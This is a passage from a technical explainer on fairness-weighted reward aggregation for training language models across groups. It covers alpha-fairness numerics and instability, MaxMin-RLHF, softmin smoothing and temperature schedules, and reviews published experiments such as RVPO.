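These are worst-case guarantees, and a much smaller α may be enough. In the two-group example, B's utility is within a factor of 1.05 of the max-min value at α ≈ 5, whereas the guarantee requires α = 15.2. The bound is close to tight only when a small loss to the worst-off group would enormously benefit every other group. It is therefore worth trying a moderate α and checking the smallest utility before using a value near 48.

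A positive shift ν weakens the guarantee, because the factor then applies to the shifted utilities. With ν = 0.5 and a max-min value of 0.433, a factor of 1.05 on the shifted scale allows the worst-off group's actual utility to fall to 0.389, 10% below the max-min value.

### Vanishing gradients

Gradients vanish for two reasons, only one of which is caused by the scale of the rewards. In the two-group example, the policy p = 0.583 gives A a utility of 0.65 and B a utility of 0.325. At α = 20, the raw weights U^−α, before multiplying by the population weights, are about 5.5 × 10³ for A and 5.8 × 10⁹ for B. If the reward models score the same responses from 0 to 100, the utilities are 65 and 32.5, and the raw weights are about 5.5 × 10⁻³⁷ and 5.8 × 10⁻³¹.

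The smaller of these is near the lower limit for positive numbers in 32-bit arithmetic, and multiplying it by a small gradient can round the result to zero. In the common 16-bit format with a maximum of 65,504, B's weight is infinite on the first scale and zero on the second. At α = 48 with rewards from 0 to 100, both weights are zero even in 32 bits, so normalizing them divides zero by zero.

The symptom is a gradient that is zero, infinite or undefined from the first step. If the weights are only tiny, the KL penalty outweighs the rewards and the policy stays at the reference. An optimizer such as Adam, which divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size, can hide the problem for a while. But it also adds a small constant, typically 10⁻⁸, to the divisor, so gradients far below that constant produce almost no update.

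To diagnose this, the developer can multiply every reward by 100 and rerun a few steps with no shift. The ratio of the weights should not change, so if training behaves very differently, the scale of the weights is to blame. The cure is to work with logarithms:

$$a_g=\log\omega_g-\alpha\log U_g,\qquad \text{share}_g=\frac{\exp(a_g-\max_k a_k)}{\sum_j\exp(a_j-\max_k a_k)}.$$

Subtracting the largest a_g makes the largest exponential exactly 1, so nothing overflows and the denominator is never zero. Computing the power mean in logarithms works just as well and keeps β close to its usual meaning. In the example, the power-mean weights are 9.9 × 10⁻⁷ for A and 1.04 for B on either scale.

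The other cause is the objective itself, which gives A almost no importance. B's weight is 2²⁰ (about a million) times A's in any units, so A's gradient has almost disappeared, and rescaling can't restore it.

Concentrating weight on the worst-off group does no harm while that group is improving. At p = 0.583, the policy should move much closer to p = 0.239 when α = 20, and B's gradient points in that direction. Concentration does harm when no policy can improve the worst-off group's utility. Suppose that every response gives B 0.325, and that the model chooses between a response worth 0.9 to A and one worth 0.4. With a uniform reference policy, β = 0.1 and the power mean, the optimal policy at α = 1 chooses the better response 83% of the time, which raises A's utility from 0.65 to 0.81. At α = 20, the optimal policy chooses it only 50.0001% of the time, so A's utility stays at about 0.65,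 with no benefit to B.

Without the KL penalty, the policy would eventually favour the better response at any finite α. But plain gradient ascent would initially be about 360,000 times slower at α = 20 than at α = 1.

The effective number of groups, 1/Σ share_g², measures how concentrated the weights are. It equals n when all n groups have equal shares and 1 when a single group has all the weight. For ten equal-sized groups with utilities from 0.40 to 0.58 in steps of 0.02, it is 9.5 at α = 2 and 2.3 at α = 20. A low number is not necessarily a problem, so the developer should also run a short stretch of training with equal weights. If the better-off groups gain and the worst-off group loses nothing, concentration was preventing improvements that hurt no group.

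Ban and Ji tried several values of α in FairGrad, where the weights depend on how fast each task improves. They measured the average performance loss relative to separately trained models.

| Benchmark | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 5 | α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor scenes, three tasks | −2.79% | −4.96% | −3.03% | −1.00% |
| Street scenes, two tasks | 6.73% | 3.90% | 6.87% | 10.54% |

On both benchmarks, α = 2 gave the best average result and α = 10 the worst. Some of this decline may be expected, because a high α is meant to trade average performance for gains on the slowest task, but the average doesn't show whether that task improved.

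### Noisy weights

The logarithm of an estimated weight is log ω − α log Û, so an error in log Û produces an error exactly α times as large in the log weight. At α = 20, estimating a group's utility 5% too low makes its weight 2.8 times the correct value, and estimating it 5% too high makes the weight 0.38 times the correct value. The small-error bias formula for sampled weights does not apply to weight errors this large.

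The number of responses needed to keep the typical weight error constant grows with the square of α. Under the uniform policy, the relative standard error of A's utility is 0.5/√n after n responses. Holding the error in A's weight to about 20% takes 25 responses at α = 2, 2,500 at α = 20 and 14,400 at α = 48.

The noise is most harmful near the optimum, where the true gradient is zero. The table shows the gradient of the two-group objective with respect to p when the policy is optimal and the weights come from a batch of 64 responses. Response 1 appears one standard error more often than expected in one column and one standard error less often in the other. The weights sum to one, and they are the only source of error because the group gradients are exact.

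| α | Optimal p | Gradient with too many copies of response 1 | Gradient with too few |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.397 | −0.044 | +0.049 |
| 20 | 0.239 | −0.25 | +0.44 |

With exact weights, the gradient always stays between −0.3 and +0.6. At α = 20, an ordinary sampling error can therefore produce a gradient near either end of that range.

Each step may also depend on fewer samples. If each group's users send their own prompts, a batch of 500 contains 50 from each of ten groups. With the utilities from 0.40 to 0.58 above, the effective number of groups is 2.3 at α = 20, so the batch is equivalent to about 114 equally weighted prompts. Even if all ten reward models score every response, errors specific to each model no longer average out when one model has most of the weight.

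A very large α also introduces a selection effect. Suppose ten groups all have a true utility of 0.5, and each estimate has an independent standard error of 0.025 (5% of the true value). The lowest of the ten estimates averages about 0.46. A nearly max-min objective then puts most of its weight on whichever group has the lowest estimate by chance, and that group changes from batch to batch.

Sampling noise can make the group weights jump around even when the group utilities, averaged over many batches, hardly change. To confirm that noise is the cause, the developer can freeze the policy, draw several independent batches and compare the logarithms of the weights. Any spread between these batches is sampling noise, and quadrupling the batch size should halve it.

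Running averages help less at large α because α also amplifies the error from their lag. At α = 20, an average that lags 4% behind a rising utility makes the weight 2.3 times too large.

### Sharp bends and switching

Even exact utilities do not make a large α easy to optimize. Suppose a small change to the policy alters group g's utility at the rate v_g. Differentiating the power mean twice along this change gives

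$$M_\alpha''=-\,\alpha\,M_\alpha\,\mathrm{Var}_q\!\left(\frac{v_g}{U_g}\right),\qquad q_g=\frac{w_gU_g}{M_\alpha},$$

where the variance is across groups and gives each group the share q_g. (The shares sum to one.) The curvature is therefore zero if every group's utility changes by the same proportion, and largest when one group gains what another loses. It also grows roughly in proportion to α. Near an optimum, gradient ascent converges only if the step size is less than 2 divided by the size of the curvature.

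| α | Optimal p | Size of the curvature | Largest stable step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.583 | 0.39 | 5.1 |
| 2 | 0.397 | 0.78 | 2.6 |
| 6 | 0.279 | 2.4 | 0.82 |
| 20 | 0.239 | 8.2 | 0.24 |
| 50 | 0.229 | 21 | 0.10 |

These limits apply to steps in p without a KL penalty. The averaged fixed-point iteration also requires smaller steps as α grows. At β = 0.1 with the power mean, the largest share η that the newly trained policy can have in each update falls from 0.70 at α = 2 to about 0.16 at α = 20.

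As alpha goes to infinity, the bend in the objective becomes a corner. The max-min objective in the example has a slope of 0.6 below p = 0.222, where A is worse off, and −0.3 above it, where B is worse off. The slope doesn't shrink near the optimum. With a step size of 0.1, training from p = 0.5 lowers p by 0.03 per step until it reaches 0.23, then cycles through 0.20, 0.26 and 0.23 forever, even without sampling noise.

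In this cycle, training follows A's reward on one step in three and B's on the other two, so the weights average 1 to 2. At these weights the two responses are equally valuable. Switching between groups can therefore substitute for intermediate weights if the steps are small. The lower utility never falls below 0.42 in the cycle, and the best possible value is 0.433. A step size of 0.01 would narrow the band tenfold, but training would need ten times as many steps to cover the same distance. For concave objectives with corners, the usual guarantee improves only with the square root of the number of steps.

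The symptom is that the groups' utilities alternate regularly, one rising as another falls, while the policy stays within a band. With the policy frozen, repeated batches give nearly the same weights, unlike in the noisy case. A larger batch does not stop the alternation, but a smaller step size narrows it.

Noise and corners also make each other worse. Luo, Upadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Softmax Weighted Switching Gradient Method for Distributed Stochastic Minimax Optimization*, point out that when several participants have similar worst-case losses, small estimation errors change which one counts as the worst. They replace the selection of a single worst participant with smooth exponential weights, as the softmin objective does.

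### Instability at α = 1.5

*α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning*, published in June 2026, reports trouble at a much smaller α. Its method trains a team of agents, each with its own policy and rewards. An action's advantage for agent j, A_j, is how much better that action is for j than the policy's average in the same situation. The method combines these into a fair advantage,

$$A_F(s,a)=\sum_j\frac{A_j(s,a)}{(\nu+V_j)^{\alpha}},$$

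where V_j is agent j's expected return from the starting state and ν is the positive shift. This is the weighted reward again, with advantages in place of rewards and a separate set of weights for each starting state.

The method's guarantee that no update lowers welfare depends on its KL penalty, whose coefficient is

$$C=\frac{4n\,\alpha\,\nu^{-1-\alpha}}{(1-\gamma)^2}A_{\max}^2+\frac{4n\,\gamma\,\nu^{-\alpha}}{(1-\gamma)^2}A_{\max},$$

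where n is the number of agents, A_max is the largest advantage in absolute value and γ is the rate at which future rewards lose value per time step. The first term comes from the curvature of the welfare function and disappears at α = 0. Since returns are positive, ν + V_j cannot fall below ν, and the curvature α(ν + V_j)^(−1−α) cannot exceed αν^(−1−α).

With ν = 0.5, this factor is 1.4 at α = 0.5, 4 at α = 1 and 8.5 at α = 1.5, but about 42 million at α = 20. Part of the increase is a change of scale, because the largest possible weight, ν^−α, also grows. Dividing by that weight leaves α/ν, which is only 40 at α = 20. The guarantee also allows for an agent with almost no return, even when no such agent exists. If every agent has ν + V_j = 1, for example, the actual weights are 1 at every α, and a penalty of 42 million would nearly stop learning.

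The practical algorithms avoid computing C. One puts a fixed limit on the KL divergence of each update, and the other clips the change in the probability of an action. Both trained agents at α = 0.5, 1 and 1.5 on two simulated dilemmas. In Harvest, agents collect apples that grow back only if enough are left. In CleanUp, apples grow only if some agents spend time cleaning a river.

Higher α generally led to a more equal distribution of apples, except with the clipped algorithm at α = 1.5 in Harvest. In CleanUp, the same algorithm had sharp drops in total apples during training. The fair algorithms collected slightly more apples than their utilitarian counterparts in Harvest, but the advantage was minimal in CleanUp. An existing method that optimizes the α = 1 objective without the theoretical guarantee did about as well as the KL-limited algorithm in Harvest, and seemed to do better than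 both new algorithms in CleanUp.

The paper attributes the instability above α = 1 to the loss of the better-off agents' terms. The lowest-performing agents then dominate the objective, and if they explore badly or get stuck, the gradients become volatile. Tighter KL limits or clipping solved only part of the problem, which suggests that curvature was not the only cause. Noise is another plausible cause, since the weights depend on a neural network's estimates of V_j, but the experiments do not separate its effect from that of curvature. An unlucky run is also possible, because the shaded bands in the learning curves show variation within a moving window of training, not between repeated runs. Instability at α = 1.5 is a reason for caution about larger values, but 1.5 is unlikely to be a general threshold.

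### MaxMin-RLHF and small groups

Developers can also skip α and maximize the lowest group utility directly. *MaxMin-RLHF* brought this approach to language models in 2024. At each step, the algorithm estimates every group's utility, picks the group with the lowest and makes an ordinary policy update on that group's reward with a KL penalty. The worst-off group therefore has a weight of 1 and the rest have 0, and the weights change abruptly when another group becomes the worst off.

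The method assigns each person to the reward model that best explains their choices, refits the models and repeats, so it does not need group labels in advance. In tests with simulated users, it had sorted everyone correctly after four rounds.

In a small test, 80% of the preference data favoured positive movie reviews and 20% favoured short ones. Training GPT-2 on a single reward produced positive reviews that were too long, while max-min training produced reviews that were both positive and short. A larger test used Tulu2-7B, and GPT-4 simulated the users and judged the results. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each trained model won against the original, first for group A and then for group B. Group B is the minority in the 10:1 data.

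| Pair of groups | Single reward, 10:1 data | Single reward, 1:1 data | Max-min |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 55.1 / 45.1 | 56.0 / 52.0 | 57.5 / 60.0 |
| Second | 54.0 / 46.0 | 53.7 / 54.0 | 54.5 / 56.0 |
| Third | 56.0 / 45.0 | 55.9 / 52.6 | 57.8 / 55.6 |

Max-min training beats the 10:1 models by 10 to 15 points for group B. However, its reward models were trained on users split evenly between the groups, so the 1:1 column is the fairer comparison. In that column, its advantage for group B is 8, 2 and 3 points. With 50 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points, so the evidence for the max-min objective itself is weak. The evidence against a single reward model is stronger, because when group A outnumbered group B by ten to one, the single model predicted only 42% of group B's choices correctly, which is worse than guessing.

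An even split also avoids the hardest case for max-min training, in which the worst-off group has provided little data. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) repeated the movie-review experiment with smaller minorities and found that the minority's score fell as its share of the data shrank. The minority's results came close to the majority's only when its share reached about 20%.

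The cause is error in each group's reward model, which generally shrinks as the inverse square root of the number of comparisons from that group. If 100 of 10,000 comparisons come from the minority, the error in its reward model is roughly ten times the majority's. Max-min training may then follow the least accurate reward model on most steps. Comparisons held out from the minority's data can reveal this error, but drawing more responses from the policy does not, because the reward model makes the same mistakes every time.

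Mukherjee and colleagues respond by having the groups share most of a reward model. Everyone's comparisons train a common layer that represents a few underlying traits, and each group has its own weights on those traits. They argue theoretically that every group's error then shrinks as the whole dataset grows. That cannot hold for very small groups. If a group has provided no comparisons, the model may learn the traits from other groups' data, but it cannot learn how much this group values each of them.

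They also calculate how much extra data is enough to identify the worst-off group. This amount grows as 1/Δ⁴, where Δ is the smallest gap between the worst-off group and any other, measured by how spread out the best policy for each group alone would be. Halving the gap multiplies the amount by 16. This is probably far more data than necessary, because confusing two nearly tied groups does little harm. The smallest estimated utility can't differ from the smallest true utility by more than the largest error in any one estimate. The measure of the gap is also doubtful, because adding a constant to one group's rewards can change which group is worst off without changing any group's best policy.

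The experiments compare separate and shared reward models, both with max-min training. In the movie-review task, the majority wants short reviews and the minority wants reviews that are mainly positive but also short. In the mathematics task, both groups value correct answers, but the majority prefers brief solutions and the minority prefers detailed, step-by-step ones. The table gives the minority's average score.

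| Minority share | Reviews, separate | Reviews, shared | Mathematics, separate | Mathematics, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

Max-min training on the true rewards scored 0.808 on reviews and 0.415 on mathematics. Reward-model error therefore hurts the minority considerably, even when it makes up 20% of the data. Sharing a layer helped at every minority size on reviews, and on mathematics when the minority was 10% of the data or less. At 15% and 20% on mathematics, separate models did better, presumably because the minority then had enough data of its own and the shared layer constrained its model.

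The separate models also scored lower on mathematics with a 5% minority than with a 1% minority. More data should not make a reward model worse, so the differences between training runs are probably larger than the reported errors of about 0.002. The two tasks suit the shared model, since the groups agree on brevity in one and on correctness in the other. A minority that wants something no other group values would gain less from the other groups' data.

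## Smoothing the objective with softmin

Max-min training switches abruptly between groups because its objective has a corner wherever the identity of the worst-off group changes. Softmin rounds off the corner. It replaces the minimum with

$$S_\tau(\pi)=-\tau\log\sum_g\omega_g\exp\!\Big(-\frac{U_g(\pi)}{\tau}\Big),$$

where the temperature τ is a positive number in the same units as the rewards. At a small τ the lowest utility dominates the sum, and softmin is close to the minimum. At a large τ it is close to the weighted average.

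### Weights, error and curvature

Differentiating softmin with respect to a group's utility gives that group's welfare weight:

$$s_g=\frac{\omega_g\exp(-U_g/\tau)}{\sum_k\omega_k\exp(-U_k/\tau)}.$$

These weights are positive and sum to one, whatever the utilities. At the utilitarian policy of the two-group example, A has a utility of 0.9 and B has a utility of 0.2. With a temperature of 0.2, A's weight is 0.029, B's weight is 0.971, and the softmin is 0.333.

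To see how far softmin can be from the minimum, look at the sum inside the logarithm. It is at most exp(−U_min/τ), because the population weights sum to one, and at least ω exp(−U_min/τ), where ω is the population weight of the worst-off group. Therefore

$$U_{\min}\;\le\;S_\tau\;\le\;U_{\min}+\tau\log\frac{1}{\omega}.$$

The chain of inequalities we used for the power mean then applies here too, so under the softmin-optimal policy the worst-off group gets at least the max-min value minus τ log(1/ω_min), where ω_min is the smallest population weight.

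The price of a small error is a sharp bend. If a small change to the policy alters group g's utility at the rate v_g, softmin changes at the rate Σ s_g v_g. The weights change as well, each at the rate −s_g(v_g − v̄)/τ, where v̄ is that same weighted average, and so

$$S_\tau''=-\frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathrm{Var}_s(v_g).$$

The variance is across groups, weighted by the welfare weights. It can't exceed half the sum of the squared rates, so the curvature per unit of squared change in the utilities is at most 1/(2τ). Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, proves that this constant is the best possible and notes that many earlier analyses assumed one twice as large. A developer who sets step sizes from the older constant takes steps half as long as the tighter bound allows.

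In the example, the rates are 0.6 for A and −0.3 for B, and at the optimum without a KL penalty B's weight is twice A's. The weighted variance of the rates is then 0.18, so the curvature is 0.18/τ and the largest stable step size for p is about 11τ.

### A penalty on unusual weights

Softmin is also the solution of a small minimization problem. For any list of weights v that sums to one,

$$S_\tau=\min_v\Big(\sum_g v_gU_g+\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(v\,\|\,\omega)\Big).$$

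The proof repeats the argument for the exponential formula of KL-regularized training, with groups in place of responses. Solving the definition of the weights for the utility gives U_g = S_τ − τ log(s_g/ω_g). Substituting this into the bracket gives S_τ + τ KL(v‖s), which is smallest when v = s.

Adding the usual penalty on the policy turns training into a game:

$$\max_\pi\,\min_v\;\sum_g v_gU_g(\pi)+\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(v\,\|\,\omega)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\rm ref}).$$

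One player chooses the policy, with a penalty of β per unit of divergence from the reference policy. The other chooses the group weights, with a penalty of τ per unit of divergence from the population shares. When τ is infinite, the weights stay at the population shares and the objective is utilitarian. When τ = 0, the weights can move without penalty, and all the weight goes to the worst-off group.

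For each fixed v, the bracket in the minimization is linear in the utilities, so the minimum over v is concave and the results for concave welfare functions apply. When β > 0, there is exactly one fixed point, the reference policy times the exponential of Σ s_g r_g/β. In the example, with a uniform reference policy, β = 0.1 and τ = 0.2, the fixed point is p ≈ 0.415, with weights of 0.295 for A and 0.705 for B.

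Lowering every group's utility by the same amount lowers softmin by that amount, so subtracting the KL penalty from the welfare function gives the same objective as subtracting it from each group's utility. With alpha-fairness, the two are equivalent only in the utilitarian and max-min cases.

### Ratios and differences

For α above 1, the logarithm of the power mean is

$$\log M_\alpha=-\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log\sum_g\omega_g\exp\!\big(-(\alpha-1)\log U_g\big),$$

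which is softmin applied to the logarithms of the utilities, with 1/τ = α − 1. There is no approximation here. An α of 2 means a temperature of 1 on the log scale, and as α falls to 1 the temperature goes to infinity and leaves the average logarithm, the Nash objective.

Softmin in its usual form skips the logarithm, so relative weights depend on the difference between two utilities, where alpha-fairness uses their ratio:

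$$ \frac{s_B}{s_A}=\frac{\omega_B}{\omega_A}\exp\!\Big(\frac{U_A-U_B}{\tau}\Big).$$

Without a KL penalty, the optimum of the two-group example is where B's weight is twice A's. For alpha-fairness this meant U_A/U_B = 2^(1/α), and for softmin it means

$$U_A-U_B=\tau\log 2,\qquad p=\frac{0.2+\tau\log 2}{0.9}.$$

When τ is above about 1.01, the formula would give a p greater than 1, so the utilitarian policy is optimal. For smaller temperatures, the table also lists the α that yields the same policy.

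| τ | Best p | U_A | U_B | Same policy at α | Largest stable step in p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.607 | 0.664 | 0.318 | 0.94 | 5.6 |
| 0.2 | 0.376 | 0.526 | 0.387 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.299 | 0.480 | 0.410 | 4.4 | 1.1 |
| 0.0217 | 0.239 | 0.443 | 0.428 | 20 | 0.24 |

The match between τ and α holds only for these rewards. If we add 1 to every reward, softmin at τ = 0.2 still gives p = 0.376, but the alpha-fair policy at α = 2 moves from 0.397 to 0.802. If we instead multiply every reward by 100, the alpha-fair policy doesn't change, but softmin at the same τ moves to 0.224, which is nearly the max-min value.

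Economists have long had both versions. *Protected Income and Inequality Aversion* contrasts the Kolm–Atkinson family, whose equally distributed equivalent scales when all incomes are multiplied by a constant, with the Kolm–Pollak family, whose equivalent is a softmin and shifts when a constant is added to all incomes. *A scalable optimization approach for equitable facility location* (2024) applies the Kolm–Pollak equivalent to people's distances from a shop or clinic, with the sign reversed because large distances are bad. The result moves from the average distance toward the longest as inequality aversion increases.

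One axiom separates the exponential family, which includes softmin, from the power family. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* requires that adding a constant to everyone's reward not change the ranking of reward lists. With five other conditions, such as treating everybody alike, this allows only softmin-type exponential aggregation and rules that give the same ranking. Zhong and colleagues had instead required that multiplying all the rewards by a positive number not change the ranking, which leads to the power family.

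So the choice depends partly on whether differences or ratios between rewards are meaningful. There is a good case for using differences when rewards are fitted to comparisons, because the comparisons determine the gaps between rewards but not the zero point. Ratios are easier to defend for quantities with a natural zero, such as pass rates or income.

### What softmin repairs

With softmin, utilities can be negative, so no shift ν is necessary. If a group with a true utility of 0.1 happens to score zero on every response in a batch, softmin at τ = 0.2 gives it at most 1.65 times its proper weight relative to the others, rather than an infinite weight.

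This also mostly solves the problem of scale, because β keeps its ordinary meaning when the weights sum to one. But τ has units, so a developer who rescales the rewards must rescale τ and β by the same factor.

A mismatch between the groups' zero points still affects softmin. Adding a constant c to one group's rewards is the same as multiplying its population weight by exp(−c/τ). For example, adding 0.2 to all of B's rewards cuts B's effective population weight to 37% of its original value at τ = 0.2, and to 0.01% at τ = 0.0217. An objective near max-min is therefore extremely sensitive to such a constant.

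Concentration and noise come back as τ shrinks. With ten equal groups, guaranteeing the worst-off group a utility within 0.05 of the max-min value requires

$$\tau=\frac{0.05}{\log 10}\approx 0.0217,\qquad \frac{1}{\tau}\approx 46.$$

If utilities are near 1, a gap of 0.05 is about as accurate as a factor of 1.05, for which the alpha-fair guarantee required α ≈ 48. If they are near 0.5, the same gap is 10% of their value, and the guarantee requires α ≈ 25. Softmin's local inequality aversion explains this pattern. When a group's utility rises by 1%, its weight relative to the others falls by about U_g/τ percent, so U_g/τ corresponds to α, and it equals 23 at a utility of 0.5.

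A small τ therefore causes the same problems as a large α. For the ten groups with utilities from 0.40 to 0.58 in steps of 0.02, the effective number of groups at τ = 0.0217 is 2.3, the same as at α = 20. An error in a group's estimated utility shifts the logarithm of its relative weight by the error divided by τ, so underestimating the utility by 0.025 multiplies that weight by 3.2. Under the uniform policy, the number of responses needed to keep the typical error in A's weight to about 20% grows as 1/τ², from 56 at τ = 0.2 to about 4,800 at τ = 0.0217. The stable step in the last row of the table above is 0.24, the same as at α = 20.

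Smoothing steadies the updates, but optimizing the worst case can still take many of them. Wang and Zou (2022), in *Policy Gradient Method For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents for the worst of many possible environments and replaced the worst case with a log-sum-exp, the mirror image of softmin. A smaller permitted error ε requires a proportionally lower temperature, which raises the curvature by the same factor. The number of updates in their guarantee therefore rises as 1/ε³, compared with 1/ε² for ordinary policy gradients, so halving the error takes eight times as many updates instead of four. These counts assume exact gradients. With noisy gradients, Luo and colleagues need on the order of 1/ε⁴ samples for their softmax-weighted method, apart from logarithmic factors. This is the standard rate for constrained problems of this type.

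Softmin can be seen as a cleaner parametrization of the same trade-off, with fewer ways to fail by accident, which makes it useful at moderate temperatures. It does not solve the problems of a large α.

### Computing it and choosing the temperature

The formula as written is fragile in low precision. If A and B have utilities of 1.9 and 1.2 and τ is 0.0217, the exponents are about −87 and −55. Blanchard, Higham and Higham (2019), in *Accurate Computation of the Log-Sum-Exp and Softmax Functions*, list the limits of each number format. In the 16-bit format fp16, anything below about −16.6 rounds to zero, so both terms vanish and softmin comes out as infinite. As with the alpha-fair weights, the remedy is to subtract the largest exponent first:

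$$a_g=\log\omega_g-\frac{U_g}{\tau},\qquad S_\tau=-\tau\Big(a_{\max}+\log\big(1+\sum_{g\neq m}e^{a_g-a_{\max}}\big)\Big),$$

where m is the group with the largest a_g. Any term that still rounds to zero was negligible next to 1. For the outer logarithm, Blanchard and colleagues recommend the library function log1p, which stays accurate when the remaining sum is tiny. They also advise computing the weights by dividing each exponential by the sum. A popular alternative subtracts the log-sum-exp inside a second exponential, and it tends to produce larger errors.

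The harder decision is τ itself. The bound gives it a meaning that people can argue about. Suppose every group has the same utility, and then one group loses while all the others gain without limit. Softmin still falls if that group loses more than τ log(1/ω_g). With two equal groups the protected amount is 0.69τ, so a developer who thinks that no gain to A could justify a loss of more than 0.1 to B should set τ = 0.144. A group with 1% of the population can lose up to 4.6τ. (At α = 2 the corresponding floor for two equal groups was half the starting utility, a proportion instead of an amount.)

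Another approach fixes how concentrated the weights are. In *One Ring to Rule Them All*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) use a power mean to combine the tokens of a response during training, and its gradient is again a softmax. For each response, they choose a target for the effective number of tokens that share the gradient, then search for the exponent that meets it. The same search can set τ for groups. With the ten utilities above, an effective number of 5 groups requires τ ≈ 0.051.

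As training brings the groups' utilities together, holding the effective number at 5 drives τ towards zero, and the weights end up tracking sampling noise. The rule therefore needs a lower limit on τ, set well above the standard error of the estimated utilities.

### Lowering the temperature during training

Many implementations start with a high temperature τ and reduce it during training. Early on, the objective curves gently, every group contributes to the gradient, and large steps are safe. Later, the objective closely approximates the minimum group utility. If the objective is concave in the policy and training converges, the schedule doesn't affect the final result, which depends only on the final τ. As τ falls, the step size should shrink in proportion to it, and the batches used to estimate the utilities should grow as 1/τ².

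Murillo-González, Ali and Liu (2026), in *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, adjust such a schedule when objectives conflict. Tchebycheff scalarization is a max-min objective that measures each objective by its shortfall from an ideal value, and the smooth version uses a softmin. Their temperature falls linearly, but it rises again whenever more than 40% of the sampled pairs of objectives have opposing gradients. They trained a ground robot to find objects, explore its surroundings and limit its exposure, and scored each method by hypervolume, which is larger when the outcomes are better on all objectives at once.

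The full method scored 0.291, against 0.200 for the best simple baseline. Little of that gain seems to come from the temperature schedule. With the rest of the method unchanged, a fixed temperature of 5 scored 0.290, dropping the brake gave 0.295, and dropping the gradual decrease gave 0.273, with standard deviations of about 0.02 throughout. A separate step that removes the conflicting part of each gradient mattered more, and without it the score fell to 0.187. The returns lie between 0 and 1, so at a temperature of 5 the objective is almost a plain weighted sum. In the update as described, the smooth weights enter through the training of the value network and don't multiply the policy gradients.

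This work also includes a smaller technique that is useful for groups, a weight floor. It reserves a fraction ρ of the total weight and splits it equally among the objectives. With equal population weights, this gives the exact gradient of (1 − ρ)S_τ plus ρ times average utility, so the floor mixes a little utilitarianism into the objective. In the earlier case where nothing can help B, who always gets 0.325, the model chooses between responses worth 0.9 and 0.4 to A. At τ = 0.0217 and β = 0.1, softmin leaves the probability of the better response at practically 50%. A floor with ρ = 0.15 raises it to at least 59% without lowering B's utility. In the running example, where the groups do conflict, the same floor lowers B's utility by only about 0.001.

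For language models, *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) reports results only for the smooth version of Tchebycheff scalarization, on the grounds that it was more stable and performed better than the hard one.

### RVPO

The largest published test of softmin on language models is Apple's *RVPO* (Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra, 2026), which trained Qwen2.5 models to answer medical questions. An AI judge marked each answer against 5 to 17 criteria written for that question. For each criterion, *RVPO* standardized the marks across 16 answers to the same question, then combined each answer's standardized marks with an equally weighted softmin. The risk coefficient k, which equals 1/τ, rose from 0.5 to 2 over 300 training steps. If an answer scored one standard deviation lower on one criterion than on another, the lower-scoring criterion got 1.6 times the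 other's weight at the start of training and 7.4 times at the end.

The table gives average scores over five training runs on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical questions with its own marking scheme. The first number in each cell is for each run's best checkpoint and the second is for its last. The variance penalty is an alternative to softmin that subtracts the variance of the marks across criteria from their mean. Softmin does approximately the same thing when the marks are close together.

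| Model size | Mean | Hard minimum | Variance penalty | Softmin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 0.178 / 0.111 | 0.180 / 0.136 | 0.172 / 0.023 | 0.180 / 0.154 |
| 7B | 0.192 / 0.022 | 0.190 / 0.041 | 0.215 / 0.160 | 0.214 / 0.152 |
| 14B | 0.207 / 0.042 | 0.243 / 0.157 | 0.222 / 0.153 | 0.254 / 0.217 |

Softmin beat the mean at 7B and 14B by more than chance would easily explain. At 3B it only tied with the hard minimum at the best checkpoint, and at 7B the variance penalty was slightly ahead of it on both measures. Softmin clearly beat the hard minimum at 7B, but at 14B the difference was about 1.5 standard errors. A single overall score from the judge, without separate criteria, reached 0.242 at 14B and finished at 0.160 at 7B. Softmin's most consistent advantage was that the models deteriorated less by the end of training.

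The evidence for the particular schedule is weak. Montero and colleagues picked it from single runs at 7B, where it finished at 0.204. A run that started k at 1 instead of 0.5 finished at 0.000, and one with a constant k of 5 had the highest peak, 0.241, before falling to 0.095. Neighbouring settings shouldn't differ that much, so luck must account for much of the difference. Over five runs, the chosen schedule finished at 0.152. In the same single-run tests, a plain mean with fixed priority weights for the criteria finished at 0.213, slightly above the chosen schedule with its adaptive weights.

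In a separate experiment on noise, Montero and colleagues chose one criterion on which the 3B models were reliably weak and flipped each of its marks with probability one half, which left it with no information. The hard minimum gave this criterion 2.10 times an equal share of the weight, and softmin gave it 1.19 times. Smoothing therefore limits the weight given to a meaningless criterion, although neither rule detects that the criterion is meaningless. Final scores hardly changed under either rule, by 0.008 at most.

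This is indirect evidence about fairness between groups of people. RVPO applies softmin to the scores of each response rather than to expected rewards, so it can't give a policy credit for satisfying different criteria in different responses. The criteria also describe one good answer, and a better model can satisfy more of them at once, whereas groups may want incompatible things.

The standardization is the most serious difference. It sets every criterion's average to zero for each question, which erases the information about who is worse off. For example, if A and B are the two criteria and the policy gives response 1 with probability p = 0.6, the standardized rewards are +0.82 for A and −0.82 for B on response 1, and −1.22 and +1.22 on response 2. Softmin scores response 1 higher only because the more common response deviates less from the average. At p = 0.4, it would score response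 2 higher. Without a KL penalty, training would push p to 1 or 0, depending on its starting value, for any k.

*APPA* comes closer to testing softmin on groups, because its weights come from raw rewards and exactly match those of softmin at τ = 0.1 with equal population weights. Its best-known results still provide limited evidence about softmin. When Gemma-2-2B predicted distributions of opinion, the fairness index finished at 0.9994 for countries and 0.994 for US groups. Both are above the 0.99 threshold at which the method switches to a plain average, so training ended with equal weights. In the ranking tasks, the index stayed below 0.9 and the adaptive weights remained in use. Nobody seems to have compared softmin of expected group rewards with alpha-fair training on the same language model.

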